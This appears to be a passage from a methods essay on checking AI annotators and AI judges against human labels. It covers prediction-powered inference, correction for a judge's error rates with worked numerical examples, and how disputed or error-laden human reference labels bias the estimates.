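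Human readers in the minority also often prevailed in the discussion. Of the 84 texts that only one of the three readers had first labelled as research, the group settled on research for 46. A majority vote on the first labels would have given those 46 texts the opposite label.

### Human anchors in two other projects

For VGGSounder, a collection of short videos for testing whether AI models recognize sights and sounds, Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used expert labels to check online workers' answers rather than to anchor a model. Four in-house experts labeled 417 clips, and the majority answer served as the "gold standard". The researchers put two of these clips in every batch of 20 that they sent to online workers, and rejected the batch if the worker's answers matched the experts' too poorly. They then merged all the remaining labels with the Dawid-Skene method.

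This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, and the threshold was lenient (an F1 score of 25%). But the check measures agreement with the experts, so a stricter threshold would remove both more careless workers and more people who notice things the experts miss.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* used its 400 human labels to set the starting values for EM and 100 further human labels to check the results. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for the type of programming task and 0.81 for the kind of help the AI tool gave. The model therefore mostly assigns the same categories as the annotators, which was the goal because the annotators had devised the categories.

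The classes may still have drifted from those categories. The annotators classified 5% of the comments with an identifiable task as improvements to existing code, but the fitted model put the share at 16% in the full collection. The difference is too large to be sampling error. The study treats the model's figure as a finding about programmers, but the two AI models may have used a broader definition of "improvement". Comparing their labels with the human ones for this category would help show whether they did.

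### When only an average is needed

Sometimes the investigator needs only an accurate average, not a correct label for every item. For example, a company may use an AI judge to estimate what share of a chatbot's answers is correct. It can then use a sample of verified answers to correct that estimate without correcting individual grades.

*Prediction-powered inference* does this by measuring the judge's average error on the sample and subtracting it from the judge's overall result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever the quality of the judge. A better judge only makes them narrower. In its simplest form, the estimate is

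share correct = (judge's share over all answers) + (true share in the sample − judge's share in the sample)

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version that multiplies the judge's figures by a number λ. If the judge is poor, a small λ makes the estimate rely mostly on the sample.

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. The investigator then verifies 400 other answers drawn at random from the same chatbot and finds that 288 are correct and 112 are wrong. The judge accepted 272 of the correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones. It therefore accepted 69% of the sample, 3 percentage points less than the 72% that are correct. Adding those 3 points to the original 70% gives an estimate of 73%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The 400 verified answers alone would have given 72%, with a margin of 4.4 points.

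The alternative is to correct for the judge's error rates, as epidemiologists have long done for imperfect tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

share correct = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where p is the share of answers that the judge accepts. In the example, sensitivity is 272/288, or 94.4%, and specificity is 108/112, or 96.4%. The formula gives (0.700 + 0.964 − 1)/(0.944 + 0.964 − 1), or 73.1%.

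This method works even if the verified answers contain a different share of correct ones than the full set, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those rates can differ when the judge grades a different chatbot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one AI judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The formula's denominator was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, which means the judge was barely better than guessing on the second. Applying one model's error rates to both can reverse a comparison, and in one subject it produced a confident verdict in favour of the less accurate model.

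Any error in the reference labels also carries over into both methods' estimates. Lee and colleagues state in a footnote that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth. Suppose the 400 labels came from people rather than evidence, and a shared misconception led those people to mark as wrong 20 correct answers that the judge had accepted. The first method's estimate would fall to 68% and the second's to 68.3%. The first method's interval would run from about 65% to 71%, which excludes the correct figure of 73%. More labels from the same people would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

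Koomullil's totals show the same thing in real data. The machines' own estimates of research funding ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. Prediction-powered correction against the same human sample removed most of this disagreement, narrowing the range to between $13.4 billion and $13.8 billion. It removed none of the disagreement between the three human readers. The corrected total was $10.1 billion, $11.3 billion or $14.0 billion, depending on whose labels were the reference.

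Adding the machines' votes to the human sample narrowed the interval by only 3%, because Koomullil had already used those votes to choose which texts people should read. In simulations with a simple random sample of the same size, the correction reduced the variance about sevenfold.

### When verification is slow or impossible

Some questions, such as forecasts for 2050, take decades to resolve, and others have no good test. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* mentions latent tuberculosis infection, which has no gold standard. Tissue samples can settle whether a patient has cancer, but doctors take them only when they already suspect it, so the verified cases tend to be those with the least surprising answers.

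If only some items can be verified, the investigator has to ask whether the others are similar. A machine that beats people on forecasts that resolve within a month might not beat them on forecasts that take ten years. Keeping every annotator's vote, with its date, at least allows a proper comparison later. The Danish researchers could test an AI system on mammograms several years old because the images and the women's later diagnoses were both on file.

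Until then, the investigator can report the results under each reading of the disputes. In the shared-misconception crowd, the investigator would state that the machine and the human majority agree on 76.5% of items, then run the analysis twice, using the humans' labels for the disputed items the first time and the machine's the second. A conclusion that holds both times does not depend on who is right about the disputes, although it could still depend on errors that both sides share. Koomullil repeated the main analyses with each human reader's labels. With the final labels, research funding grew by an estimated 34% between 2020 and 2024, with an interval of 18% to 53%. With the first reader's labels, the interval extended down to zero, so even the conclusion that funding grew depends partly on whose labels one accepts.

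Another option is to estimate a range instead of a single value. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for tests without a perfect standard, describes a method that gives upper and lower limits for a test's sensitivity and specificity. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes similar limits that Chen, Rambachan and Tamer developed for panels of AI models. These limits allow the models to share errors in any way, but they require outside information about the models' accuracy. The range may be too wide to show whether the machine or the humans are right, but if nobody can verify any of the disputed items, the data may not support anything more precise.
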